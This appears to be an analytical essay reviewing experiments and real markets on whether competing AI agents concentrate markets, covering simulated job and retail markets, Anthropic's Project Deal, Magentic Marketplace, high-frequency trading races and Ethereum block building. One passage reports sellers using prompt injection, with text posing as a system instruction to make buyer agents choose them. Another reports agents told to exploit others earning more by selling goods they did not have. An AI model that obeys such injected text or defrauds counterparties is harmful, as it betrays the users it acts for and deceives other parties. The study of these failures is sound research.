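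Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator bids 3, a checker bids 5 and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays the organisers 2 and receives 3 from the calculator, gaining 1. The calculator pays 3 and receives 5 from the checker, gaining 2. The checker pays 5 and collects 10, gaining 5. An agent therefore makes money by leaving the problem in a state that another agent will pay to take over. Agents also pay rent from time to time, and altered copies of the richest agents replace those that run out of money.

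One of these societies went from solving 16% of a set of mathematics problems to solving 57%, while a single unrestricted agent running on the same model solved 52%. The societies were small, with 10 to 17 agents (John, 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*).

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over. For a series of questions about company finances, they gave each specialist one of four tools, such as a search of company filings, and then added an agent that had all four. The number of generalists rose around the eleventh and twelfth tasks but soon fell back to one. Two groups of specialists, one searching company filings and the other searching the web, grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' prompts, since a specialist's prompt came to contain precise rules for one job while the generalist's accumulated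 vague advice about many.

This result offers some hope that niches will keep a market varied, but all the agents ran on the same model, so the generalist had wider access than the specialists but no greater capability. A generalist with a much better model might have won. The specialists also needed one another to finish a task, whereas two agents bidding for the same coding job do not. Variety across roles did not prevent dominance within a role. In at least one run where the task was to design computer chips, one lineage of planners kept winning the auctions.

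The paper's theory allows for a monopoly. If several agents collude, the payments among them cancel out, and the group survives as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders. Such a cartel could take over the society. An owner of several agents would be in the same position without arranging collusion.

### Reputation and users' experience

Neither of these experiments has clients who choose among sellers. AI-Work, the simulated job market that Chiu and colleagues built, does. In each round, an agent either bids on up to five jobs or sits out to train. The platform gives each bid the score

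q^0.6 / x^0.4,

where q is the agent's reputation for that type of job, from 0 to 1, and x is its price as a fraction of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for the full budget scores 0.87. To match it, a rival with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid 49% of the budget. After adding a little randomness, the platform assigns jobs to the best-scoring agents, up to each agent's job capacity. The quality of the finished work then changes the agent's reputation.

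Chiu and colleagues first ran the market with 100 agents that made random choices, so any concentration had to come from the rules and luck. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score, because a good record in one type gave an agent no advantage in the others. The researchers also varied job capacity from one to eight. Higher capacity raised the Gini coefficient sharply when there were few types of job, since the agents with the best reputations could accept all the work they won, but it made much less difference when there were many types.

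Chiu and colleagues conclude that with one type of job, a single agent can dominate the whole market, but a Gini coefficient of 0.70 doesn't establish that. The coefficient would be 0.70 if 30 of the 100 agents shared the work equally and the other 70 had none (an HHI of 333), or if one agent had 71% and the other 99 split the rest equally (an HHI of about 5,050). If one agent had all the work, the coefficient would be 0.99.

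In a separate test, eight language models competed against one another and against two simple programs that followed fixed rules. The market had four types of job, and the researchers ran it ten times for 100 rounds. These were the average shares of income:

| Agent | Share of income | Average winning bid, as a fraction of the client's budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 0.74 |
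| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 0.76 |
| Fixed-rule "specialist" | 7.1% | 0.91 |
| Fixed-rule "greedy" bidder | 5.2% | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 0.86 |

The squares of these shares add up to an HHI of about 1,160, not far above the 1,000 of ten equal agents. But the shares are averages across runs, and different models did well in different runs, so this figure is too low for a typical run. The average of a squared share equals the square of the average share plus the variance. Judging by the margins of error that Chiu and colleagues report, the HHI within a single run was probably around 1,600, which is still only moderately concentrated under the US merger guidelines.

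The winner, GPT-OSS-120B, is a model that anyone can download, and it competed on price. It won its jobs at 55% of the client's budget, far below every rival. Bidding this low is safe in AI-Work because the simulation leaves out the cost of computing, so no bid can lose money. In a real market, this strategy would depend on how cheap the model was to run or how long its owner could afford losses.

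How an agent reasoned also affected its market share. In another set of markets, all the language-model agents ran on GPT-5, and some had a prompt telling them to assess their own strengths, study their rivals and plan ahead. Those agents averaged 14.3% of the market, while agents with only a standard instruction to reason step by step averaged 9.7%. Such leads should fade quickly, since a rival needs only the text of the prompt to catch up.

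Chiu and colleagues suggest that platforms give agents with weaker reputations a better chance of getting work, so that a well-known agent doesn't shut out the rest. *Economy of Minds* uses a strong version of this rule by setting a new agent's bid slightly above everyone else's the first time it is eligible to act, so every newcomer gets at least one chance to prove itself.

Users' own experience can concentrate a market even without public ratings. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users asked competing language models factual questions. At each step, five users asked one question each. They mostly chose models that had served them well, occasionally tried others, and adjusted their preferences based on whether the answer was correct. There were no prices and no limit on how many questions a model could answer.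 Six models competed for 100 steps, and then a seventh joined for another 100.

The researchers did this twice. In one version the latecomer was Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven models. In the other, Qwen3 was there from the start and the latecomer was DeepSeek V3.2, whose accuracy was middling.

| Latecomer | HHI before | HHI after | Qwen3's share before | Qwen3's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
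| Qwen3 | 1,941 | 2,430 | none | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,177 | 3,789 | 52% | 58% |

If the seven models had shared the questions in proportion to their accuracy, Qwen3 would have received 29% of them and the HHI would have been about 1,800. The users' learning concentrated the market well beyond that, because users return more often to a model that gives them good answers, and a model with unlimited capacity never has to turn anyone away. In both versions, the market became more concentrated after a new competitor entered, though new entry usually reduces concentration.

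Arriving late reduced an agent's share of the questions. In its first 100 steps, Qwen3 won 52% of the questions when all the agents started together and 36% when its rivals had a head start. The extra rival it faced in the second case explains only a small part of the gap, since shares in proportion to accuracy would have been 33% and 29%. Luck also affected the shares. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 were almost equally accurate, but before Qwen3 arrived they had 21% and 14% of the questions.

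Ten users are too few for much confidence in the exact figures. The simulation also favours concentration because its users can always tell whether an answer is correct, so the best model reliably gains from its quality. The models also never improve, so a leading model keeps its lead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real suppliers release new capabilities almost every month.

An early experiment of this kind, *CompeteAI* (2023), had language-model agents run two rival restaurants in a virtual town. Chiu and colleagues cite it as evidence of winner-take-all dynamics. But a market with only two sellers has an HHI of at least 5,000, so this one was highly concentrated from the start.

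### Retailers that reinvest their profits

In AI-Work, agents can't spend their earnings on anything, such as more capacity or a better model, so income can't fund growth that brings in more income. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this loop. Its market has 20 retailers, each run by a different language model, and a retailer that makes a profit can buy more stock the next time.

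Each of the 20 retailers starts with 22,500 units of money. At every step, the retailers bid against one another for 1,000 items of eight kinds, which together cost at least 300,000. Each retailer then sets its prices and writes an advertising slogan. Two hundred buyers arrive, each with hidden tastes, such as a liking for bargains or for ethical goods. Each buyer considers only 12 retailers and buys from the cheapest of them that has stock. Retailers whose slogans fit a buyer's tastes are more likely to be among the 12. The market ends after six steps, and the researchers ran it ten times.

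The paper's measures of the whole market look much milder than "winner-take-most", the abstract's description of the result. Over the six steps, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and the top-four share from 23% to 33%, while the HHI stayed between about 800 and 1,000. Twenty equal retailers would have a top-four share of 20%, so the leaders had pulled ahead only moderately. Later in the paper, Zheng and colleagues call the market an oligopoly with several winners.

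These measures cannot all describe the same shares. If the top four of 20 retailers hold 23% between them, the HHI can be at most 575. The Gini coefficient and the top-four share appear to measure wealth, including each retailer's starting money. Adding each model's average profit to its initial 22,500 gives the top four 31% of all wealth, close to the reported 33%. The HHI must measure something else, perhaps sales.

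The equal starting sums make wealth look even long after profits have stopped being so. The paper's table of results gives the profit of each model, and these were far more concentrated:

| Measure | Top-four share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the end, including starting money | 33% | about 600 |
| Profit, by retailer | 73% | about 1,730 |
| Profit, by supplier of the model | 88% | about 3,400 |

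Gemini 2.5 Pro made 31% of all profit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made another 22%. Both come from Google, so profits are much more concentrated when grouped by supplier. The 14 least successful retailers together made 15% of the profit. "Winner-take-most" therefore fairly describes how profits were distributed, but it does not yet describe how much money each participant held.

Success depended mainly on getting stock. A retailer's profit had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of demand it could meet, but only 0.16 with how well its slogans fit buyers' tastes. A retailer that lost the auctions had nothing to sell, so its money did not grow, while the winners had more to bid with each time.

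Some of the losers weren't really competing. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, placed no valid bids in any of the ten runs and made no profit. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are less likely to fail at filling in a bid. That should narrow the gap between the weakest models and the rest, but it might not narrow the gap between a good retailer and the best one.

### Why the results differ

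The simulations differed greatly in how much they limited each agent. In the AI-Work test with language models, an agent could carry out three of the up to 16 jobs offered each round, so no agent could approach a monopoly unless most of the other jobs went unfilled. Money limited the agents in *Market-Bench*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with about 59,000, enough to buy only a fifth of one step's stock even at the lowest prices the supplier would accept. The models in Kim and colleagues' simulation had no such limit, and the leader reached 58%.

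Run length matters most where success compounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wealth grew 2.6-fold in six steps. At that rate, it could have bought the entire stock after about ten more steps. It might not have kept up that pace, because retailers' profit margins were already shrinking, but six steps are too few to tell. AI-Work lasted 100 rounds, but running it for 1,000 would probably change little, because the only things that accumulate in it are skill, which has a ceiling, and reputation, which fades.

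Reputation fades quickly in AI-Work, unlike in most real rating systems. In the test with language models, each new result halved the weight of all earlier ones, so a job five jobs ago counted for a thirty-second as much as the latest. An agent could not rely on an old record, and a newcomer was at little disadvantage for lacking one. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, the first job counts as much as the thousandth. Reputation faded more slowly in the market with random agents, where a result lost half its weight after about four more. This may be one reason that market was so unequal when it had only one type of job, though the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

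Varied work reduced concentration wherever researchers tested it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. AI-Work's random agents built up skill in each type of job separately, which favors specialization, whereas a good language model tends to be good at many things. When Chiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 64 language-model agents, going from 4 types of job to 16 lowered the Gini coefficient only from 0.66 to 0.57. Agents may also ignore available niches. The buyers in *Market-Bench* fell into four groups with different tastes, but the retailers soon settled on similar slogans instead of each targeting one group. Zheng and colleagues think the retailers were imitating one another rather than working out what buyers wanted.

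Copying is the hardest factor to judge, because none of these markets has an owner who can run several agents and keep what they all earn. Pilgrim and colleagues copied successful agents but gave them no clients to compete for. Agents in AI-Work compete for clients but cannot use their income to make copies of themselves. A real owner could use an agent's income to make copies that also compete for clients. In the AI-Work test, an owner with six copies of GPT-OSS-120B could carry out 18 jobs per round, more than the whole market offered.

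## Experiments with agents that trade on behalf of buyers and sellers

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real people's belongings, unlike the simulated markets. For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded items owned by 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

### Project Deal

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging program, without asking the employees for approval. One employee ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over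 $4,000.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once and told nobody which was real until the end. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because this assignment was random, a difference in results is unlikely to come from one group having better things to sell.

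| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| People who preferred their Opus results | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models really did equally well. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the first three results are significant.

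The average price was $20.05, so Opus had a price advantage of about 13% as a seller and 12% as a buyer. The difference in the number of deals was proportionally larger, since the average person took part in fewer than six per market. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another.

The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals. The models were assigned at random, but the agents chose their trading partners, and Anthropic notes that the figures might overstate Opus's effect if it found better opportunities. This matters little for concentration, because skill at finding keen buyers also helps an agent earn more.

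The owners' bargaining instructions made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the gain was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

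People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

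The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues for one week using company money. Strangers might have bargained harder. Anthropic was also testing its own products, and it sells both models, so it would benefit from a finding that the stronger one gets better deals. Random assignment makes the basic result credible, but the dollar figures may not apply to other markets.

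In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to trade, and the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short of ideal mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

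### Bargaining between unequal models

Other researchers have measured the bargaining edge with made-up deals, which they can run by the thousand. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing. Weak sellers got 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did when facing a strong buyer, and weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did when facing a strong seller.

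Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' shortfall as lost profit, but their figures are for the sale price. The seller's costs stay the same, so profit falls by a much larger percentage than the price. If profit is normally a quarter of the price, a 14% lower price cuts profit by more than half.

GPT-4.1 made the most profit by balancing price against the risk of losing the sale. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average. An agent that grows by reinvesting its profit needs both good prices and completed deals.

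Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and measured how the two sides split the total gain from the deal (the surplus). GPT-5.2 got 52% of the surplus when it bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5-mini got only 35% as the buyer. The buyer's share was thus about 17 percentage points higher when the stronger model was buying.

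Capability was a much weaker predictor of bargaining results when the models came from different suppliers. Against the other suppliers' best models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Liang and Xu argue that this limits what can be concluded from Project Deal, which compared two models from one supplier. Upgrading to a more capable model from the same supplier should get an owner better terms, but a highly capable model from another supplier can still concede too easily.

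Each agent's prompt included a number for how quickly a deal lost value with each extra round of talks, and both sides knew both numbers. These numbers affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they were the more patient side and 26% when the seller was. By contrast, instructions had no clear effect in Project Deal, probably because a request to "negotiate hard" mostly changed the agents' manner, whereas the patience number changed what they were trying to maximise. Any owner can give an agent a more patient setting for free, but in a real market the other side would have no reason to believe it.

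Part of the gap between strong and weak models is also easy to close. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, compared with less than 1% for the better models. Ordinary software that checks whether a contract is profitable could catch most of these mistakes.

### Magentic Marketplace and the first offer

In these experiments, a better agent wins by getting better terms. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found in *Magentic Marketplace* that an agent can also win by answering first. Their simulated market, built mostly by Microsoft researchers, had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another.

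A customer's agent starts with a request, such as crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, which returns names and short descriptions. It then messages some of the businesses to ask about their menus, prices and amenities. Their agents reply and send order proposals, and the customer's agent pays for one. The customer's gain is

V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set V at twice the average price. If the food normally costs $20, a suitable order at that price brings a gain of $20, and the same food without live music brings a loss of $20. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all customers.

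When the agents started with the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary search, lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to the figures on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page.

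The researchers then tested whether order alone affected the agents' choices. The best models showed little preference for any position in the search results, but every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first of three proposals 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-4o 100%. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

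The size of that advantage is uncertain. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 purchases, so a 14-fold advantage may mean 14 purchases against one. The advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. There is little doubt about the direction of the bias, because it appeared in every model that bought anything.

The claim about quality is weaker. The businesses in the test of search position were identical, and if those in the proposal test were too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. A direct test would have agents choose between a poor offer that arrives early and a good one that arrives later. Welfare fell when agents received longer lists of search results, which is better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted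 whichever proposal came first, but they did not isolate this cause.

If buyers' agents do behave this way, selection will favour fast sellers, and a restaurant will gain more from a quicker agent than from a better cook. Speed could also concentrate a market more than quality does. Because customers' tastes differ, a slightly better restaurant wins some and loses others, but a slightly faster one can win them all. Financial trading firms have long competed on speed in this way. An agent marketplace could weaken the incentive to be fast by holding proposals for a minute and delivering them together.

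Sellers in this market could also win by deception. Some used prompt injection, adding text to their descriptions that looked like a system instruction to choose them. When GPT-4o was the buyer, all the payments went to the manipulative seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

Later work suggests that dishonest agents can earn more over longer periods too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, ran second-hand markets with 100 agents for 30 simulated days and then continued them for a week under different instructions. Agents told to exploit other traders earned an average of $33 that week, compared with $20 for agents with ordinary instructions, and most of the difference came from selling things they did not have. In a market that lets sellers keep such earnings, agents can get ahead through fraud as well as skill.

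### Do newer agents still settle early?

Newer models are better at comparing offers, but they still stop looking too soon. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose from pairs of hotels, reversing the order half the time. Five small, older models picked the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the offers themselves, though not always to price. These models saw both hotels at once, so they did not have to decide whether to wait for another offer. Their success suggests that the first-proposal bias comes largely from failing to wait, which better waiting rules could fix.

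Some evidence is less favourable. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how marketing affects AI shoppers, reports that they strongly favour options that come first.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine mock shopping sites. Each task had exactly one best product and was run twice, once on a neutral site and once on a site with common sales tactics, such as sponsored listings and fees that appear late. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 79% of the time on the neutral sites and 17% on the sites with sales tactics. With little reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model, fell from 91% to 54%. In a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, it used much more reasoning but never found the best product in 50 attempts, each time buying an acceptable one from the first page.

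Moving one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top raised its sales from none in 60 attempts to 48. Before the move, the agents had looked at the product in 45 of the 60 attempts, so the slot did more than make it visible.

The problem can be partly fixed. When Li and colleagues made GPT-5.6-Sol write down the user's aims before browsing and check its decision before paying, it found the best product in 80% of attempts in the large shop. More reasoning raised its success rate in the smaller shop from 52% to 90%.

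None of these three studies repeated Microsoft's test with proposals that arrive one after another, so it is unknown whether the latest models would still pay the first seller to answer. It is plausible that they would, because they tend to stop at the first acceptable product.

### From a better bargain to a larger share

An edge in each deal does not by itself concentrate a market. If the 69 people in Project Deal had all traded equally, the HHI among owners would have been 145. If half of them had made two more deals than the rest because they had Opus, the stronger model, the HHI would have risen only to 150. The increase is small because many people had Opus and the market closed before anyone could build on a lead.

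Concentration would require winners to reinvest their gains in a way that brings further gains, and rivals to be unable or unwilling to catch up. In a hypothetical market, resellers put all their money into stock each week, buying items for $20 and selling them for $21, so they grow by 5% a week. One reseller gets a stronger agent with the edge Opus had in Project Deal, so it buys at $17.55, sells at $23.68 and grows by 35% a week. If this reseller starts with 1% of the market and its rivals never upgrade, it has 99% after about 37 weeks. If the rivals rent the same model after four weeks, its share stops growing at 2.7%.

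No experiment here measured either condition. In Project Deal, Anthropic paid participants in gift cards at the end, and nobody with Haiku could upgrade to a better model. Customers and businesses in Magentic Marketplace did not learn or change. BazaarBench kept its records for 37 simulated days, but none of the 31 actions open to its agents let them buy a better model. Anthropic and Zhu et al. both say that better agents might reinforce economic inequality, but their experiments do not test this.

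Reinvesting profits may eventually stop improving an owner's agent. Once an owner can afford the best model on the market, more money doesn't buy a better one, and every other owner who can afford it has the same model. Money can still buy more reasoning, which takes more computing. But in Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 did no better with more than a medium amount of reasoning, and in Liang and Xu's, extra reasoning sped up negotiations without changing how the two sides divided the surplus. An owner could instead spend the money on stock or on more copies of the agent, which adds deals even if it doesn't improve them.

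Whether rivals upgrade depends partly on whether they know they are losing. Project Deal's survey suggests they may not, and people who don't notice a worse deal have no reason to change agents. This probably applies more to consumers than to businesses. Someone selling an old bike sees one price and has nothing to compare it with. A firm that makes thousands of trades can give half of them to another model and compare the profits, much as Anthropic did. Consumers who stay with weak agents would lose money to sellers in general, but that would not help one seller pull ahead of another whose agent is equally good.

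Advantages that only one participant can hold at a time are more durable. Every seller can rent the same model, but only one can answer first or hold the top sponsored slot. If buyers' agents keep stopping early, a successful seller could spend its profits on that slot, make more sales and outbid its rivals for the slot again. The platform could also auction the slot and keep most of the gain itself, which would leave the sellers roughly equal.

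## What happened in markets where trading programs already compete

Trading firms have long run programs that compete to react first, and on the blockchain Ethereum, programs compete using transactions that their rivals cannot see. Most of these programs follow fixed rules rather than using language models, but they resemble AI agents in the ways that matter most for concentration: they act without anyone approving each step, and their owners can copy them and spend the profits on better software or faster equipment.

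The comparison with AI agents is weaker in other respects. A share in a company is the same whoever sells it, so a trader can't make up for being slow with better work, and trading has fewer niches than coding or translation. Both differences should make trading more concentrated than most markets for AI agents. But the owners of trading programs are professional firms that measure their losses closely, so they should catch up with a leader sooner than consumers who don't notice a bad deal.

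### How a latency race works

Suppose a firm offers 1,000 shares of a fund at £10.00. The price of a related contract jumps on another exchange, making the fund worth £10.02. Every fast trading firm sees the jump at almost the same moment. The firm that made the offer sends a message to cancel it, and the others send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, that buyer gains £20 at the offering firm's expense, and everyone else gets a notice that they were too late. One firm still wins even if all the firms have the same information and equipment. Traders call this a latency race, because the firm with the shortest delay, or latency, wins.

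Ordinary market records leave out orders that failed, so they don't show who lost a race or even that there was one. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning shares in 350 large UK companies. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message arrived too soon to be a response to the first. The cutoff for "too soon" was the time the exchange needed to answer the first message, typically about 150 millionths of a second, plus 29 millionths, the fastest reaction they observed from any trader.

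For the 100 largest companies, the average stock had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have come as close together as they did in a race only once or twice a day. A stock's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the trading by value. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2.

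Other traders pay for these races, because a firm that makes standing offers expects to lose some of them and so sets a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that the sums at stake each year are about £60 million in the UK and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain, because they assumed that races elsewhere are about as profitable, relative to the amount traded, as they were in London.

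### A handful of firms at the front

Each race has one winner, but several firms shared the wins. The most successful firm won 21% of races among the largest stocks, the next two won 18% and 15%, and three more won about 9% each. Together, these six firms won 82% of races. The HHI for race wins is about 1,300, which is moderately concentrated under the US merger guidelines.

No firm could reliably beat the other leaders. The top firm won 21% of races but was the first to miss out in 18%, and the second-ranked firm lost more races than it won. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers put a message ahead of one that had arrived slightly earlier.

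Firms can also buy speed. If one firm builds a faster microwave link between two cities, its rivals can build one too, and none can send a signal faster than light. Leads among the six firms therefore faded quickly, a pattern linked to stable shares in the replicator model. Firms outside the group would have needed the links, specialised hardware and space beside the exchange's computers just to take part. They won fewer than 20% of races, although they had made 58%, by value, of the offers to buy or sell that racing firms accepted.

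The data cover only nine weeks, so it is unclear whether the same six firms were still in front the following year. At about that time, the head of a US trading firm told one of the researchers that seven firms in the US were on the "lead lap". This suggests that a small leading group was normal, but it doesn't show how long firms stayed in it.

### Private orders on Ethereum

Competition among programs produced a much more concentrated market on Ethereum, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain jointly. Every 12 seconds, the system randomly picks one participant, called a validator, to add a block of new transactions. The order of transactions in a block can be worth a lot of money, because a program that sees a large purchase coming can buy the same asset just before it and sell just after it at a higher price. Programs called searchers look for such opportunities and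 pay to have their transactions put in the right place.

Most validators leave the arranging of transactions to specialists called builders. A builder's software collects transactions, looks for the most profitable arrangement and bids for the right to fill the block. The validator takes the highest bid, and the builder keeps whatever the block earns above that bid. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* that over 92.5% of blocks came from this auction as of December 2025.

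Private order flow, meaning transactions that searchers or apps send only to chosen builders, lets a builder outbid its rivals and still keep a profit. If every builder saw the same transactions, competition would push bids up until almost nothing was left for the winner. Suppose two builders can each earn 0.10 ether (Ethereum's currency) from transactions that both can see, and one of them also has private transactions worth 0.05. The builder without private transactions can't bid more than 0.10 without losing money. The other bids slightly more than 0.10, wins and keeps nearly 0.05.

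Winning then brings a builder more private transactions. A searcher whose opportunity may vanish within seconds wants a builder that will probably win the next block. A builder that wins half of all blocks takes 24 seconds on average to get a transaction in, while one that wins 5% takes four minutes. Searchers also prefer to deal with few builders because each one that sees a profitable trade might leak it. So the leader gets the most valuable transactions, which let it bid more and win more often. Latency races lack this feedback loop because the money a firm makes by winning one does not itself make the firm faster.

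### From many builders to Titan

In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. For most of 2023, builders competed mainly on algorithms for choosing and arranging transactions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave no one a lasting advantage because blocks are public, so rivals could study and copy a clever arrangement. One leading builder of that period, builder0x69, later declined.

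Concentration rose sharply after October 2023, when exclusive deals became the main source of advantage. By September 2024, the builders Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7% of the market, which implies an HHI of at least 3,800. Zhang and colleagues identified 75 exclusive sources of transactions, which provided 71% of builders' trading-related revenue over the two years to August 2025. Programs competed in the same auction before and after the change, but rivals could not copy exclusive deals the way they could copy algorithms. This contrast is good evidence that the source of a lead matters more than its size.

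Zhang and colleagues go further and call centralisation an inevitable outcome of the auction's design, but their evidence for the causes is too weak to support that claim. They rely partly on correlations between a builder's market share and its income from exclusive transactions. A builder collects that income only from blocks it wins, so the two would rise together even if exclusive transactions did not help it win. They also found that some small builders with exclusive transactions stayed small.

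The market changed again in 2025, when Beaverbuild gave up its own builder and joined BuilderNet, a network whose operators share transactions inside secure hardware. BuilderNet's founders wanted to decentralise block building, but *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) reports that nearly the opposite happened. Before the change, Titan and Beaverbuild each built about 40% of blocks. BuilderNet was slower because of its secure hardware and could not offer custom services, so several of Beaverbuild's best sources of transactions stopped favouring it. The trading bot Maestro moved to Titan, and one of the largest searchers began sending transactions to all builders equally.

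The latest figures show that builders' surplus, the money left with them after paying validators, is much more concentrated than the number of blocks they build. Rated's live dashboard, *PBS Landscape*, shows Titan with 51% of roughly a day's blocks, BuilderNet with 30% and a newer builder, Quasar, with 16%. The HHI for blocks is about 3,700, much the same as in 2024. But in August 2026, Rosenmayr and Samadi estimated Titan's share of the surplus at 80% to 85%. Titan's share alone implies an HHI of at least 6,400 for surplus. Many of the other builders' blocks earned them next to nothing. Quasar, for example, specialises in blocks with almost no surplus and wins about 70% of them.

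In mid-2025, Titan kept about 30 cents for every dollar its blocks paid to validators. A year later it kept more than 80 cents, while most other builders kept about 20. A builder only has to beat the second-highest bid, so one would expect it to keep more after a strong rival leaves. Some of this money later goes back to searchers as refunds, so Titan's actual profit is lower.

Rosenmayr and Samadi nevertheless deny that Titan has permanent market power, because searchers can leave whenever another builder serves them better. Their figures come from public data, but their fund has invested in Titan's parent company, which is a reason for caution. The decline of Beaverbuild, which had 40% of the market but lost its best sources within about a year, does support their view. But the sources that chose a new favourite mostly chose the builder that was already ahead. A newcomer usually has to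 pay validators more than its blocks are worth until it wins often enough to attract searchers, as Titan once did. In September 2025, builders lost money on 70% to 82% of all blocks. The market is open to challengers that can afford such losses, so it is less open than Rosenmayr and Samadi suggest.

### Making a tiny lead worth less

In 2015, Cramton, Budish and Shim proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges stop handling orders one at a time and instead hold frequent batch auctions, collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would then help only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction closed, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. The rest of the time, every fast firm's order would reach the same auction. The firm with the outdated offer could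 cancel it, and if it didn't, the buyers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price toward what the shares were worth.

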